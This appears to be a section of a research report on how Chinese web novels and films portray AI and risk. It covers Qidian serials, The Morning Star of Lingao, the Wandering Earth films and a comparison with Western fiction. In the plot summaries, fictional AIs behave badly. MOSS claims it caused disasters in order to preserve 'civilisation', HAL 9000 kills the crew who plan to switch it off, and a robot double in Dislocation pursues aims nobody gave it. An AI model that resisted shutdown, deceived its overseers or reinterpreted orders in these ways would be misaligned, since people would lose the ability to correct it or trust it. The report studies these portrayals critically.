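Unlike most of the novels and stories discussed so far, web novels are sold a chapter at a time as they are written, which limits the kinds of danger their plots can contain. They also have a far larger audience than print science fiction, so their content matters more to any theory about public attitudes.

### Paid by the chapter

On Qidian, one of the largest sites, the opening chapters are free and readers then pay for each new one, usually a few hundredths of a yuan per thousand characters. They also cast monthly votes, and the serials with the most votes rise in the rankings, where more people find them. Fanqie, a rival site owned by ByteDance, gives chapters away and sells advertising. On either site, authors earn more by keeping people reading longer.

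Web novelists write at a punishing pace. *Losing Money to Be a Tycoon*, a comedy in Rule's guide to web novels, ran to 1,673 chapters between 2019 and 2021, an average of at least three every two days. *Lord of Mysteries* (2018–2020) has 1,418 chapters, and an industry veteran told Rule that it attracted more paying readers than any other Chinese web novel.

Authors on this schedule need a danger that the hero can partly overcome this week and that can return, bigger, next month. Rival sects and business competitors are ideal. An AI that is cleverer than everyone and wants them dead is much harder to use, because it should win by chapter 50, and if it doesn't, the author has to keep explaining why. Authors can get round this by weakening the AI, giving the hero an AI of his own, starting the story after the disaster, or writing something short. Liu Xuan's *At This Moment, I Exist* (2025),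 in which an alien announces that the unloved third of humanity will be wiped out, is complete in 59 chapters.

If few web serials turn out to feature an AI that defeats humanity, the reason may be that writers publish daily and have to keep a story going for hundreds of chapters, rather than anything about Chinese culture.

Web novelists are also exposed to one of the present harms of AI. The literary scholar Zheng Wei describes "story workshops" that use language models to produce fiction in bulk, while the author acts as a creative director and trims the results (*数智时代网文创生的媒介融合与技艺通变*, 2026). Zheng warns that the books are becoming more alike, that the human part of the work is becoming mechanical, and that copyright ownership is unclear. Authors in this position could have strong feelings about AI even if they write fiction about other subjects.

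### *The Morning Star of Lingao*

*The Morning Star of Lingao*, the web novel that foreign writers on Chinese technology now discuss most, is set in the seventeenth century, so it is about technology in general rather than AI. In the novel, about 500 people from modern China travel back to the Ming dynasty, land on the island of Hainan and build an industrial society from scratch. The technology writer Afra Wang profiled it for WIRED in January 2026 under the headline "You've Never Heard of China's Greatest Sci-Fi Novel". In a podcast interview, *Afra Wang on "The Morning Star of Lingao"* (Kuo, 2026), she explained that "greatest" was ironic. She finds the book too badly written to enjoy.

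Ma Qianzu, one of the lead writers, got in touch after the profile came out and told Wang, in *First, Dig the Latrines*, that the novel grew out of a conversation on an internet forum around 2006. Time-travel stories were very common then, but nearly all of them sent one person back to change history. Someone on the forum asked how many people it would take to build a new society from nothing. The best guess was a few hundred, about as many as were taking part in the discussion. Each participant wrote a section, and nearly all the active ones have counterparts in the story. Xiao Feng later took charge of the plot and turned the novel into a commercial serial. Ma estimates that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people contributed.

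Ma, a structural engineer, began by writing a recommendation to dig latrines. He reasoned that infectious disease would threaten the several hundred settlers long before political legitimacy became a problem, and that whoever volunteered for the dirtiest job would gain authority over the rest. This is how an engineer might think of danger, as a problem that a competent person sees early and already knows how to fix.

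Readers' enthusiasm helped the novel rise, but so did a deputy editor at Qidian, a fan who used his discretion to display it prominently. He told Ma that the classic *Water Margin* was the only successful ensemble novel written in Chinese, and that he was giving *Lingao* a chance to be the second.

In the book, the 500 travellers govern through a Senate, and the natives have no political rights. Ma defends this by arguing that whoever holds the most advanced means of production should hold power. He also says that power has to be transparent, because "a machine with no manual can't be repaired," and that the travellers at least state the arrangement openly.

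He also says the contributors were all deeply dissatisfied with Chinese politics and felt the country's institutions were unworthy of its industry. This counts against the "state" half of the state-and-growth account, since these people became enthusiastic about technology without the government's encouragement and partly out of frustration with it. Ma thinks today's restrictions guarantee there will be no second *Lingao*. The authorities also police other kinds of web fiction. According to Imbach (2024), in *Digital China*, some *danmei* writers, who are mostly women writing romances between men, have faced criminal charges.

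In Ma's view, the travellers deserve power because only they can interpret and use the archives they brought with them. The same principle would seem to put an AI in charge if it could use such knowledge better than any person, an awkward consequence that Ma does not discuss.

### The Industrial Party

*Lingao* is the favourite novel of the Industrial Party, a loose online movement whose members measure national progress by industry and engineering. They are typically young men with a background in science or engineering, according to the glossary entry *Industrial Party* from the Center for Strategic Translation, an American group that translates Chinese political writing.

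The current took shape on forums in the early 2000s. Palladium's *China's Exit to Year Zero* (2021) traces it to men such as Zhong Qing, an electrical engineer who published *Scrub Dishes or Study?* in 2005. Zhong compared China to a student who goes to America and washes dishes for quick cash instead of studying. Washing dishes stood for making cheap exports, and studying stood for developing key industries and science, which he wanted the state to support through protection and investment.

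The nationalist writer Wang Xiaodong named this current in a 2011 essay, which the Center for Strategic Translation's *A Study of the "Industrial Party" and the "Sentimental Party"* presents in English. He divided the Chinese into a party of industry and a party of sentiment, whose members he accused of wasting their time on rhetoric and art. "Let the Americans sing and dance while we smelt our iron," he wrote. The translators' introduction stresses that he credited China's rise to its engineers and technicians, regardless of which party was in power.

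People with these views have an obvious reason to like *Lingao*. The Opium War of 1839 to 1842 began what Chinese schools teach as a century of humiliation, and the usual explanation is that China lacked modern industry. The travellers arrive about two hundred years earlier and introduce that industry, so technology saves the nation before the humiliation can begin. Afra Wang thinks the writers revered industrial capacity "to the point of blindness".

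The Industrial Party's best-known argument about risk came after two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people. Many journalists blamed the rush to build. Ma replied that cars kill far more people than trains, so a country that gave up railways for cars would have more deaths. He accused the press of speaking only for the visible victims and ignoring "the statistical dead".

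This is a good argument about trains, because both kinds of accident have happened often enough to count, and it could also be a good one about self-driving cars. It doesn't help much with loss of control or existential risk, where there are no past disasters to compare. Someone who learned to think about technology from the Wenzhou debate might well dismiss a warning about human extinction as another sentimental complaint.

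The Industrial Party's influence is hard to gauge. A blogger known as Shenzhen Ningnanshan, who had nearly 700,000 followers on the social network Weibo, listed robotics and AI among the industries that China should use to break Western dominance, and government policy is similar. But Palladium notes that officials could have reached the same ideas independently, and that anonymous forums and secretive policymaking make it hard to show who influenced whom. Afra Wang told Kuo that *Lingao* is popular only within a niche, though the niche includes many of China's elite technologists. She also said that China is now past its Industrial Party phase, and that young people would rather "lie flat" and avoid work than strive. If she is right, the Industrial Party cannot explain much of the optimism that pollsters find today.

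### A Chinese *Methods of Rationality*?

Afra Wang introduces *Lingao* to Western readers by comparing it to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, serialised online between 2010 and 2015. His Harry has a scientific education and studies magic by experiment. The story drew many readers to LessWrong, Yudkowsky's forum about clear thinking, and some of them went on to work on AI risk. Wang argues that both communities had a sprawling novel that attracted members, who then began rethinking politics and technology from first principles.

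The readers do seem alike, since both books appealed to technically minded people, mostly men, who enjoy seeing a problem solved properly. The Center for Strategic Translation also compares the Industrial Party to the "Rationalist Movement" around LessWrong. But it offers the "Dirtbag Left" and the "New Right" as equally good comparisons, so it is evidently comparing how these groups stay united online, not what they believe about AI.

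The two books differ in what they present as dangerous. In Yudkowsky's story, a prophecy suggests that Harry may destroy the world, and he ends up bound by a magical vow not to. The threat is a brilliant, well-meaning person with more power than he understands. In *Lingao*, the brilliant people with new powers are the rescuers, and the danger is that everyone else lacks those powers. Fans of Yudkowsky's story have already practised the kind of worry that AI safety researchers have, whereas *Lingao* gives its fans practice in working out how to build a steel industry.

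### Ma Qianzu on AI

Ma is nevertheless worried about AI. He told Wang that the world may be only 24 months from "rupture", then widened this to "Two years, maybe five." Wang finds his outlook similar to that of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe soon and so cannot plan for the long term.

The similarity is in the timing. Ma talks about people losing their economic value, never about machines escaping control. He recalls an internet regulator who held up a new smartphone about a decade ago and called it a peripheral device for the human brain. The regulator thought the gap between people who could use such devices well and people who couldn't was approaching the gap between humans and great apes. Ma believes AI is now widening this gap and that most people will end up on the wrong side of it.

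His argument starts from his old job. In 2003 his design institute in Suzhou was offering 100,000 yuan a year, a large salary at the time, to anyone who could build a semi-automatic calculation system in Excel. He reckons that at least 60% of the staff at most companies did routine work that 2005 technology could have automated. They kept their jobs because a boss could tell them what to do in ordinary speech, but this no longer protects them because AI now understands speech too.

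This is why he considers AGI almost irrelevant. He does not know whether anyone can build it, but he thinks existing AI is enough to displace 99% of people, and he sees no meaningful difference between 99% and 99.9%. He gives no calculation for the 99% figure, and his own experience of no longer hiring research assistants supports a much more modest claim.

Ma therefore fears a present harm, the loss of jobs on an enormous scale. He suggests this could be deadly, pointing to the Bengali weavers ruined by British textiles and saying that many people normally die when farming societies lose their livelihoods within a generation. When Wang asked whether he expected something like a cull, he answered, "Or an opportunity, depending on your position." He tells people to keep their minds sharp and "Move faster", and does not suggest slowing AI down. His advice closely resembles the rush for the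 "last bus" that Zilan Qian describes. His first priority is exercise, so that he will live to see more of what happens.

Ma's life is also some evidence against the idea that growth makes people hopeful. In 1992, as he was finishing primary school, he dug frozen maize roots out of a teacher's field to heat the classroom. He has seen as much material progress as anyone, and he concludes from it that the next five to eight years will be more disruptive than the last thirty. He is one unusual man, but his video programme has two million subscribers, so many people in China have at least heard this view.

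### Immortals who ally with AI

AI is part of the plot in *Forty Millenniums of Cultivation*, a serial of about ten million characters by Sun Junjie, who writes as Woniu Zhenren. It belongs to the very popular genre of cultivation fiction, in which people practise Daoist alchemy to gain powers and eventually become immortal. Sun moves the alchemists into the far future and makes them scientists and engineers. They train at schools that resemble research universities and then work for sects that resemble corporations. By the fourth of seven stages, a cultivator's mind can live apart from the body, much like a mind uploaded to a computer.

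The main villains are the most advanced human cultivators, who run an empire that exploits everyone below them and broadcasts deadly contests to keep people entertained and frightened. A breakaway Federation believes that the strong have a duty of care to the weak. Its people fight off demons, discover that the demons are mutated humans, and invite them to join. They also ally with artificial intelligence, which they accept as another form of life.

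This serial supports the philosophical version of the cultural account better than any other discussed here. Bing Song thought that the idea of Daoist immortals had prepared people for AI, and in this story the immortals and the AI end up on the same side. Linking immortals with computers has a distinguished history in China. Qian Xuesen, the founder of the country's missile programme, predicted in a 1996 letter that people who fully merged with computers would be superhuman, and called them immortals.

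However, Sun took his setting from *Warhammer 40,000*, a British tabletop game, and the Federation accepts both AI and demons because its heroes oppose an empire that treats outsiders as resources. Other cultivation serials are more hostile to technology. The literary scholar Zhange Ni (2024) interprets the cultivators who struggle to merge with the Dao as digital workers making money for someone else. In a newer variety, rebels call on monsters inspired by the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft to overthrow the established order. Ni sees these serials as an attack on a capitalist system that uses digital technology to exploit people. On this reading, they resemble cyberpunk, the genre that mainland readers supposedly missed.

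### The "system"

In many web serials, an unexplained program that readers call "the system" attaches itself to the hero, sets tasks and hands out rewards such as money or skills. The cook in *1984: Starting from a Bankrupt Sichuan Restaurant* uses one to unlock recipes. The more money the hero of *Losing Money to Be a Tycoon* loses, the more his system pays him, but the products he hopes will flop keep becoming hits. Like Wei Yahua's robot wife, he has a goal that someone else set, and his efforts to meet it keep going wrong.

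A tireless program that helps its user get ahead sounds a lot like an AI assistant. If readers see it that way, a great many Chinese people have spent years reading stories about a friendly AI, and that would be much better evidence for the cultural account than a children's book from 1978.

There are signs that readers of these serials don't wonder whether the system has a mind of its own. The student who recommended the restaurant serial to Rule called its system "supernatural". A film producer suggested four ways of reading *Losing Money*, including as an ordinary worker's fantasy of a perfect workplace, but none concerned who made the system or what it wants. Rule connects web novels with LitRPG, fiction that borrows the levels and rewards of role-playing games. Han Moyong (2026) similarly argues in *网络文学的数据库形式及其美学转向* that genre web fiction has taken the form of a database. Readers may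 see the system as players see the points table in a game, which they seldom imagine has a mind.

Authors can also make the rules of a game the enemy. In Fou He's *The Protagonist Is Getting Sick of This*, a woman trapped in a dating game plays it over and over until she loses patience and smashes the menu that limits her choices. The reader who recommended it saw it as a rebellion against patriarchy. The same device can be used to tell a story about losing control of AI, as in the American series *Dungeon Crawler Carl*, which Rule thinks has the flavour of a Chinese web novel. The program that runs the series' deadly game is explicitly an AI, and its owners gradually lose control of it.

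Qidian lets people comment on individual paragraphs, so researchers could easily settle the matter by checking how often readers of these serials call the system an AI, a god or a cheat code.

### Millions of works and a handful of studies

Hardly anyone has studied how web fiction treats AI. *Robot Narratives and Ethical Constructions in Chinese Online Science Fiction* (Bao and Chen, 2024) comes closest. It sorts the robots into five types and describes robots as integral to the genre. The five types indicate the range of portrayals, but not how often robots are kind or murderous across the genre.

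Other scholars have mostly looked at single works or at different subjects. Two of the 13 chapters in *Chinese Science Fiction* (Song, Isaacson and Li, 2024) are about online fiction, one by Hua Li on *Forty Millenniums* and one by Heather Inwood on imagined spaces. Xun Libo, in *元宇宙时代人的存在之思*, discusses one serial, about people seeking immortality in a virtual world. Huang Yuhao (2025), in *从边缘叙事到文化工业*, covers science fiction serials more broadly, but as an industry. Researchers would also have trouble agreeing on which serials to include. Huang counts *Lord of Mysteries* as a landmark of Chinese science fiction, while Rule's industry veteran describes it as inspired by Western fantasy.

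The length of Chinese web novels makes the genre hard to survey. Reading *Forty Millenniums* at 500 characters a minute would take more than eight working weeks, and it is one work among millions. Anyone who calls Chinese web fiction friendly or hostile to AI is generalising from a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

Language models now make a proper survey feasible. Researchers could draw a random sample of a thousand serials, weighted by readership, and have a model classify how dangerous any AI in each serial is and what happens to it. People would need to check only a small share of the results.

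## AI in Chinese film and television

*The Wandering Earth* (2019) and its 2023 sequel, which both feature the AI MOSS, have reached far more people than any Chinese magazine story. *‘Wandering Earth 3’ script keeps being revised amid China’s rapid tech progress* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the first film took 4.687 billion yuan at the box office and the sequel 4.043 billion. At 40 to 50 yuan a ticket, each film sold roughly 80 to 120 million tickets, while *Science Fiction World* sells about 100,000 copies a month. If any Chinese stories have changed what the public thinks about AI, it is most likely these films, in which MOSS is not obviously a helper.

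### MOSS in the first film

By 2075, engines have pushed the Earth out of its orbit, and it is leaving the solar system. MOSS runs the space station that flies ahead to guide it. MOSS has a red camera eye and a calm voice but no body. As the Earth passes Jupiter, the planet's gravity starts to pull it in, and thousands of engines fail.

MOSS puts the crew into hibernation and steers the station away. Liu Peiqiang, a Chinese astronaut whose son is on Earth, gets out of his pod and accuses MOSS of deserting. MOSS answers that it is following a plan the world government authorised. The station carries 300,000 frozen human embryos, 100 million crop seeds and a digital archive of human civilisation. MOSS has calculated that nothing can save the Earth, so staying nearby would risk losing the station as well.

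Rescuers on the ground try to ignite Jupiter's atmosphere so that the blast will push the Earth clear, but the flame falls just short. Liu uses a bottle of smuggled vodka to set fire to MOSS, whose last remark is that it is too much to expect humans to stay rational. He then flies the station into the flame and dies, and the Earth survives.

Judging by this film alone, MOSS did what it was told. The government had approved the plan, and much of the blame therefore belongs to the officials who accepted the same calculation. However, Liu could overrule MOSS only by burning it, which is close to loss of control even if MOSS never disobeyed anyone.

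### From the order to the harm

The sequel, *The Wandering Earth II*, is set earlier, mostly between 2044 and 2058, and gives MOSS a history. Liu Cixin wrote the novella behind the first film, but RADII's *Liu Cixin Reviews New Film Adaption of His ‘The Wandering Earth’* reports that he called the sequel "completely an original work by the film's creators", so this history is the invention of the director, Frant Gwo, and his co-writers. In the sequel, MOSS is the newest of the 550 series of quantum computers, the 550W, which reads "MOSS" when turned upside down.

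The harm comes about in four steps:

1. People give the computer an order. South China Morning Post's *The Wandering Earth II* describes its task as preserving humanity "at all cost".
2. Governments hand over the work. In 14 years the 550 series helps to build 5,321 engines and replaces a great many industrial workers. Zhou Zhezhi, an elderly Chinese diplomat, sighs that these things will replace everyone sooner or later. The 550W then takes charge of the other machines.
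3. The computer works out what the order requires. In a scene during the closing credits, MOSS says that the best way to continue human civilisation is to destroy humanity.
4. The computer acts. In the same scene, MOSS takes responsibility for an attack on a space elevator in 2044, the Moon's fall towards the Earth in 2058 and the Jupiter crisis of the first film. It also lists a disaster still to come, a violent flash of the Sun in 2078.

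"Humanity" in the first step has become "human civilisation" by the third. An order to protect people would rule out killing them all, but a computer could protect a civilisation by keeping its embryos and archives safe on a space station. MOSS tries to do this in the first film. Ma Zhao, a scientist in the sequel, says that a civilisation without people means nothing. Wei Yahua's robot wife made the same kind of mistake as MOSS with her husband's papers.

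A smaller scene shows the same problem. The 550W interviews Liu Peiqiang for a post on the space station and asks which members of his family should get places in the underground cities. He would give up his father-in-law so that his wife can look after their son. The 550W would give up Liu's wife, who is ill, and send the boy underground with his grandfather, which is what eventually happens. A viewer's review on Peliplat, *Rating C+|The Wandering Earth II*, points out that Liu and the computer have the same purpose but disagree about what is "optimal".

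### What the film leaves to the audience

MOSS's own claim is almost the only evidence that it caused the disasters. The engines on the Moon fail just after the scientist Tu Hengyu loads a copy of his dead daughter's mind into the 550W, but the film never shows how the upload led to the failure. When human saboteurs attack the space elevator in 2044, the audience has to guess whether MOSS steered them, helped them or merely did not stop them.

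Many viewers also suspect that MOSS arranged the car crash that killed Tu's daughter. Asked about this on his publicity tour, Gwo neither confirmed nor denied it. According to Qilu Evening News (2023), he said that 5,000 crashes happened around the world at the same moment, that Tu was driving legally when a lorry hit him, and that this was a set-up for the third film. His answer makes an accident very hard to believe, but he didn't say who was responsible or why.

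Some viewers even wonder whether the Sun is really dying. Early in the sequel, Liu asks his trainer whether there is really a solar crisis, and the trainer says there must be, because otherwise the fighting would have no purpose. Captions also announce disasters years before they happen, as if someone had scheduled them. Neither film confirms that the Sun is healthy, and the trainer's answer is only weak evidence for it.

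### Moving the Earth or uploading minds

The sequel's characters disagree about whether humanity should survive by moving the Earth or through the Digital Life Project. The project would record people's memories and have a computer work out how each person would respond to anything new, so that a copy of the person could live on in a virtual world. UTS's *Wandering Earth II* (2023) notes that the Chinese delegates favour moving the Earth and the Americans favour uploading.

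In Liu Cixin's novella, people argue over whether to stay with the Earth or leave in spaceships. According to Qilu Evening News, Gwo told audiences that he had replaced this argument with a struggle between the real and the virtual. His change gives computers a much bigger part in the story.

The world government bans digital life, and some supporters of the technology turn to terrorism. Tu breaks the ban for his daughter Yaya, who died at five. He has a recording of her that can run for only two minutes, in which she sometimes cries and asks him to let her out. The 550W is powerful enough to give her a complete digital life, so he locks himself in with it and uploads her.

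The film doesn't settle whether the uploaded copies are conscious and continue the lives of the people who made them. If so, uploading would let humanity survive without the Earth. If the copies only imitate those people, a world that chose uploading would have gone extinct.

The story presents moving the Earth as the right choice, but the plan succeeds partly because of an upload. The engines can fire together only if the internet is working, and Tu drowns in a flooded Beijing data centre while trying to restart it. His digital copy finishes the job with Yaya's help. A viewer could oppose uploading everybody and still be fond of the two uploaded characters.

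Yi Zeng, who works on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that MOSS in *The Wandering Earth II* shows what AI may do when it lacks emotions and does not understand people, while love drives the digital Tu and Yaya to help the Earth. He said the film had strengthened his wish to build "emotion-equipped, human-friendly AIs". Characters in most of the Chinese novels and stories also respond to a frightening machine by wanting a better one. Zeng traces his career, however, to an American film, Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001).

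### Villain, benefactor or test of unity

MOSS is easiest to read as a villain because it says destroying humanity is the best course and claims to have caused disasters that killed enormous numbers of people.

The case for MOSS as a benefactor starts from how badly people cooperate in the film. At one point 91% of Americans do not believe in the plan to move the Earth, and the US Senate is considering pulling out. Then the Moon begins to fall, and every country gives up its nuclear weapons to blow it apart. Perhaps MOSS saw that people unite only in an emergency and gave them one emergency after another. The first film weakens this reading, because MOSS gives up on the Earth and leaves, while a benefactor who wanted people to cooperate would have stayed to see whether they did.

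UNSW's *What the sci-fi blockbuster Wandering Earth II can teach us*, by the doctoral students Yimin Xu and Guangyi Pan, interprets the disasters as a test of whether humanity is willing to unite. This explains the departure better, because humanity seemed to have failed the test near Jupiter. It fits less well with the statement about destroying humanity, unless that was also part of the test.

Xu and Pan object that the film presents results as the only measure of an action, and that the survivors praise the AI's intelligence and forget what they lost. They compare this with Chinese policies such as zero-COVID, in which officials treated individual losses as necessary. Their point about sacrifice is fair, since 300 astronauts volunteer to die on the Moon in the climax. The claim that survivors praise the AI fits the film less well, because MOSS makes its disclosure to Tu's digital copy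 and the living never seem to hear of it.

*The Disaster Empire in The Wandering Earth 2* (2025) argues that the danger in the film lies in the political system, where the constant threat of catastrophe holds together a society that combines authoritarian government with capitalism. A viewer who accepts this argument would be more worried about emergency powers than about quantum computers.

MOSS's motives matter less for AI risk than for the plot, because a computer that secretly drops the Moon on people for their own good is as far beyond human control as one that hates them. All three readings of MOSS therefore make the sequel a story about loss of control and existential risk. The Chinese authorities allowed it into cinemas at the busiest time of the year.

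The films also give viewers little reason to think that a government would deal with such a machine. In the first film, the world government authorises MOSS's plan, and an astronaut temporarily stops MOSS by using vodka to start a fire. In the second, the government fails to notice what MOSS is doing.

### What audiences noticed

Most of the recorded reaction to the films is about China rather than AI. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese audiences were proud of the special effects and the home-grown technology on screen. Yun Feiyang, a Beijing film critic, told the newspaper that the sequel was "an ode to collectivism". Gwo wrote in People's Daily that only a strong country can support a strong science fiction industry.

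The fiercest argument over the first *Wandering Earth* film was about propaganda and the film's star, Wu Jing. RADII's *The Wandering Earth* describes how people gave the film one star on the review site Douban, some admitting that they had not watched it, and how its defenders responded with many five-star ratings. Both sides then gave Douban's own app one star.

Foreign critics can overlook the AI as well. Achouche's *Review of The Wandering Earth II* discusses floods, nuclear weapons, Chinese leadership and a metal nut stamped "made in China", but does not mention MOSS. The omission is understandable, because the sequel is mainly a disaster film, lasts nearly three hours, and leaves MOSS's explanation until after the credits begin.

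The film also has a much more likeable machine than MOSS, a robot dog called Benben. 海峡都市报's *《流浪地球2》中的“硬科技”* (2023), a newspaper article on the film's technology, singles out Benben as endearing and memorable. Children who saw the sequel may well remember the dog better than the computer. The ticket sales therefore show that a huge audience saw a story about dangerous AI, but not how many people took it as a warning.

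### Gwo's caution and a chatbot called MOSS

Gwo has spoken publicly about the dangers of real AI. In June 2023 he called on the authorities to create a department to set limits and rules for AI, according to Global Times' *As AI generated videos gradually improve, sense of crisis for filmmakers aroused* (2023). At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai a month later, he joked that he now had to say "please" and "thank you" to AI to leave himself a way out.

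The joke about machines taking over reflected a worry about work. Gwo said that the image generator Midjourney could produce masses of concept art overnight, while an experienced designer might need a week for one scene, and that directors no longer found the human version competitive. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told the same forum that there was no need to be anxious because AI was only a tool. Gwo, who directed China's biggest films about AI, was more nervous than Zhang, but he was also learning to use the technology in his own productions.

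His models were largely American. Asked which science fiction films had influenced him, he told China Film Insider's *CFI Interview* that his favourites were *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator 2* and *Interstellar*. MOSS's red eye plainly recalls that of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*. Like the novelists who said they began by imitating Western authors, he drew on Western work, which makes it hard to treat MOSS, the most famous fictional Chinese AI, as the product of a separate tradition.

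Fudan University in Shanghai released a chatbot called MOSS on 20 February 2023, about four weeks after *The Wandering Earth 2* opened. So many people tried it that the site soon crashed. The developers clearly had the film in mind, since their sample code, copied on AlphaNeural's *moss-base-7b*, includes a question about who directed *The Wandering Earth*. The model names the director correctly but adds that the film grossed more than five billion yuan, although neither film grossed that much.

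The researchers' use of the name MOSS is weak evidence that they see the character as a friend. The sequel was still in cinemas, so the name was sure to attract attention, and engineers everywhere like ominous names. There is better evidence that MOSS did not frighten customers. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, let the film-makers build its cooling equipment into the 550W and treated this as good publicity. It expected audiences to find the machine impressive, even though the plot makes it responsible for the end of the world.

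Another Fudan academic, the philosopher Xu Yingjin, is more worried about such films. His *阐释的偏差* argues that science fiction films have made AI better known and indirectly won it commercial and official support, but have also given the public needless hope and panic. He blames storytelling, which favours humanlike robots with abilities that real systems lack. MOSS is a partial exception because it looks like a security camera and never pretends to be a person.

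### A robot that liked meetings

Chinese cinema featured a rebellious machine long before MOSS. In Huang Jianxin's *Dislocation* (1986), an engineer named Zhao Shuxin is promoted to head of a department, finds that his job consists of meetings, and builds a robot double to attend them for him. The robot comes to enjoy official life and begins to argue with Zhao, who eventually destroys it.

The film is mainly a satire on bureaucracy, in which the robot goes wrong by learning to enjoy what officials do all day. It is also a small case of loss of control, because the robot has aims that nobody gave it and is destroyed at the end. Huang made the film at a state studio only three years after the campaign against "spiritual pollution", which suggests that a robot could be a safe way to laugh at officials.

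Robots in children's films tend to be kinder, though they are not always harmless. *Next Gen* (2018), an animated film based on a Chinese web comic, is about a lonely girl who befriends a robot. A technology mogul plans to wipe out humanity by distributing household robots that are secretly bombs, and the girl's robot gives up its memories of her to stop him. The film could teach children that robots can be loyal friends, but also that the people who supply them may be dangerous.

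*The Shadow's Edge* (2025), a police thriller starring Jackie Chan that earned more than 1.2 billion yuan at the box office, depicts AI closer to today's. Thieves in Macau outwit the police's AI surveillance system, so the police bring back a retired expert in following people on foot. The film mocks reliance on machines, but its solution is more skilful surveillance by humans, so it does not show whether the censors would approve a film whose heroes bring down a working surveillance system.

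The best-known recent television example is *Three-Body* (2023), a 30-episode adaptation of Liu Cixin's novel that premiered a week before *The Wandering Earth II*. In the series, hostile aliens send proton-sized computers to spy on humanity and sabotage physics experiments. These machines are intelligent and extremely dangerous, but they are perfectly loyal to the aliens, so viewers have reason to fear whoever controls them but not a machine revolt.

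### The third film

*The Wandering Earth III* may reveal what MOSS wants. China Film, the state company behind it, told investors in September 2026 that its first part would open at the Spring Festival, which begins in early February 2027, according to 第一财经's *中国电影：《流浪地球3》(上部)计划于春节档登陆院线* (2026). 中国电影报道's *沈腾杨紫琼加盟流浪地球3定档2027春节档* (2026) confirmed the date in October and named the comedian Shen Teng, Michelle Yeoh and Christoph Waltz as new cast members. In late November, Gwo said that shooting was not completely finished and that he was mostly editing, according to 生活帮's *郭帆称流浪地球3还没剪完* (2026).

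Advances in real technology have made *The Wandering Earth 3* harder to write. The script was still changing in August after two and a half years of work, and Gwo described a "desperate pride" at how fast China's technology was advancing. *流浪地球3全程跟进AI技术发展* (中国电影报道, 2026) reported that Wang Hongwei, the script adviser, said in June that the team had followed developments in AI throughout, and that these had influenced both the writing and the film's ideas about AI's future. When Gwo introduced MOSS in 2019, audiences could already talk to voice assistants and simple chatbots, but not to one that could write an essay or a computer program. Most people who see the third film will have used one that can.

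## How Chinese portrayals compare with Western ones

To find out whether Chinese stories portray AI differently, we have to compare them with Western stories of a similar type. A murderous computer in a Chinese film is weak evidence against the cultural account if Western films have ten times as many, and a kind robot is weak evidence for it if Western children grow up with just as many kind robots.

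### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. A hope can turn into its matching fear if people lose control of the AI. For example, a general may hope that an AI weapon will give him power over his enemies, but if he loses control of it, it may turn on him.

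The scheme fits stories from both traditions:

| Hope | Fear | Western story | Chinese story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *Transcendence* (2014): a woman uploads her dying husband's mind and comes to fear it | Hao Jingfang, "Immortality Hospital" (2017): a hospital secretly replaces dying patients with clones |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: nobody needs us | Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (1947): robots protect people so thoroughly that they may do almost nothing for themselves | Wang Jinkang, *行歌三叠* (2026): people live in comfort and lose their purpose |
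| Gratification: AI fulfils our desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another | *Her* (2013): a lonely man falls in love with his operating system | Hao Jingfang, "Where Are You" (2017): a man's digital double comforts his girlfriend before he can |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us | *The Terminator* (1984): an American defence network tries to exterminate humanity | *千年回溯* (2019), a web novel: people develop AI to fight alien invaders and lose control of it |

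Chinese stories easily fill every row. This supports the sceptics' view a little, since most of the works Cave and Dihal cite are Western, but the categories are so broad that stories from almost any country would fit. The scheme also doesn't show how often each theme appears.

A country could also have plenty of stories about helpful AI and still have a nervous public. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cave and other researchers asked people in Britain about eight common AI narratives, and a strong majority of the eight caused more concern than excitement. If these were the same four hopes and four fears, at least one of the hopes must have worried people more than it excited them.

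### MOSS and HAL 9000

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is the obvious counterpart to MOSS. They have the same red eye, and each runs a spacecraft on a voyage past or towards Jupiter. HAL reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find. When they discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills four of the five people on board. The survivor, Dave Bowman, gets back into the ship through an emergency airlock and removes the modules of HAL's mind one by one.

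In both films the trouble starts with orders from people in charge. According to the sequel *2010*, officials had told HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, which conflicted with its basic task of reporting information accurately. MOSS, in the first *Wandering Earth* film, carries out a plan that the world government approved. HAL looks worse than MOSS in these films, because it kills people who want to switch it off, while MOSS only abandons people it thinks are doomed. MOSS looks worse after the second Chinese film, in which it claims responsibility for dropping the Moon on the Earth.

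In both films, one astronaut disables the computer. But Bowman is alone by then, whereas Liu Peiqiang's sacrifice completes a rescue that many people on the ground have been attempting. The Chinese film therefore gives a group much more of the credit.

HAL also gets a second chance, which MOSS has not had so far. In *2010*, its designer reactivates it and tells it the truth, and it stays behind so that the astronauts can escape. From these four films alone, one would conclude that Western audiences are more forgiving of computers than Chinese audiences are.

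Long before MOSS, Western writers also worried about machines that obey too literally. Urbanomic's *Cultivating Intelligence* recounts how Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, compared such machines to "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a family wishes for money and receives it as an insurance payout for their son's death. Wiener said magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The order for MOSS to preserve humanity goes wrong in the same way.

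### Two robot wives and a suburb full of them

"Helen O'Loy" (1938), by the American writer Lester del Rey, is a good match for Wei Yahua's two stories about a robot wife. Two men give a household robot emotions, and she falls in love with one of them, who marries her. She makes herself look older as he ages, and when he dies she chooses to be destroyed. In *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis on Chinese and English-language science fiction, Xiuqi Huang (2024) notes that Isaac Asimov was touched by this robot who was "everything a loyal wife should be".

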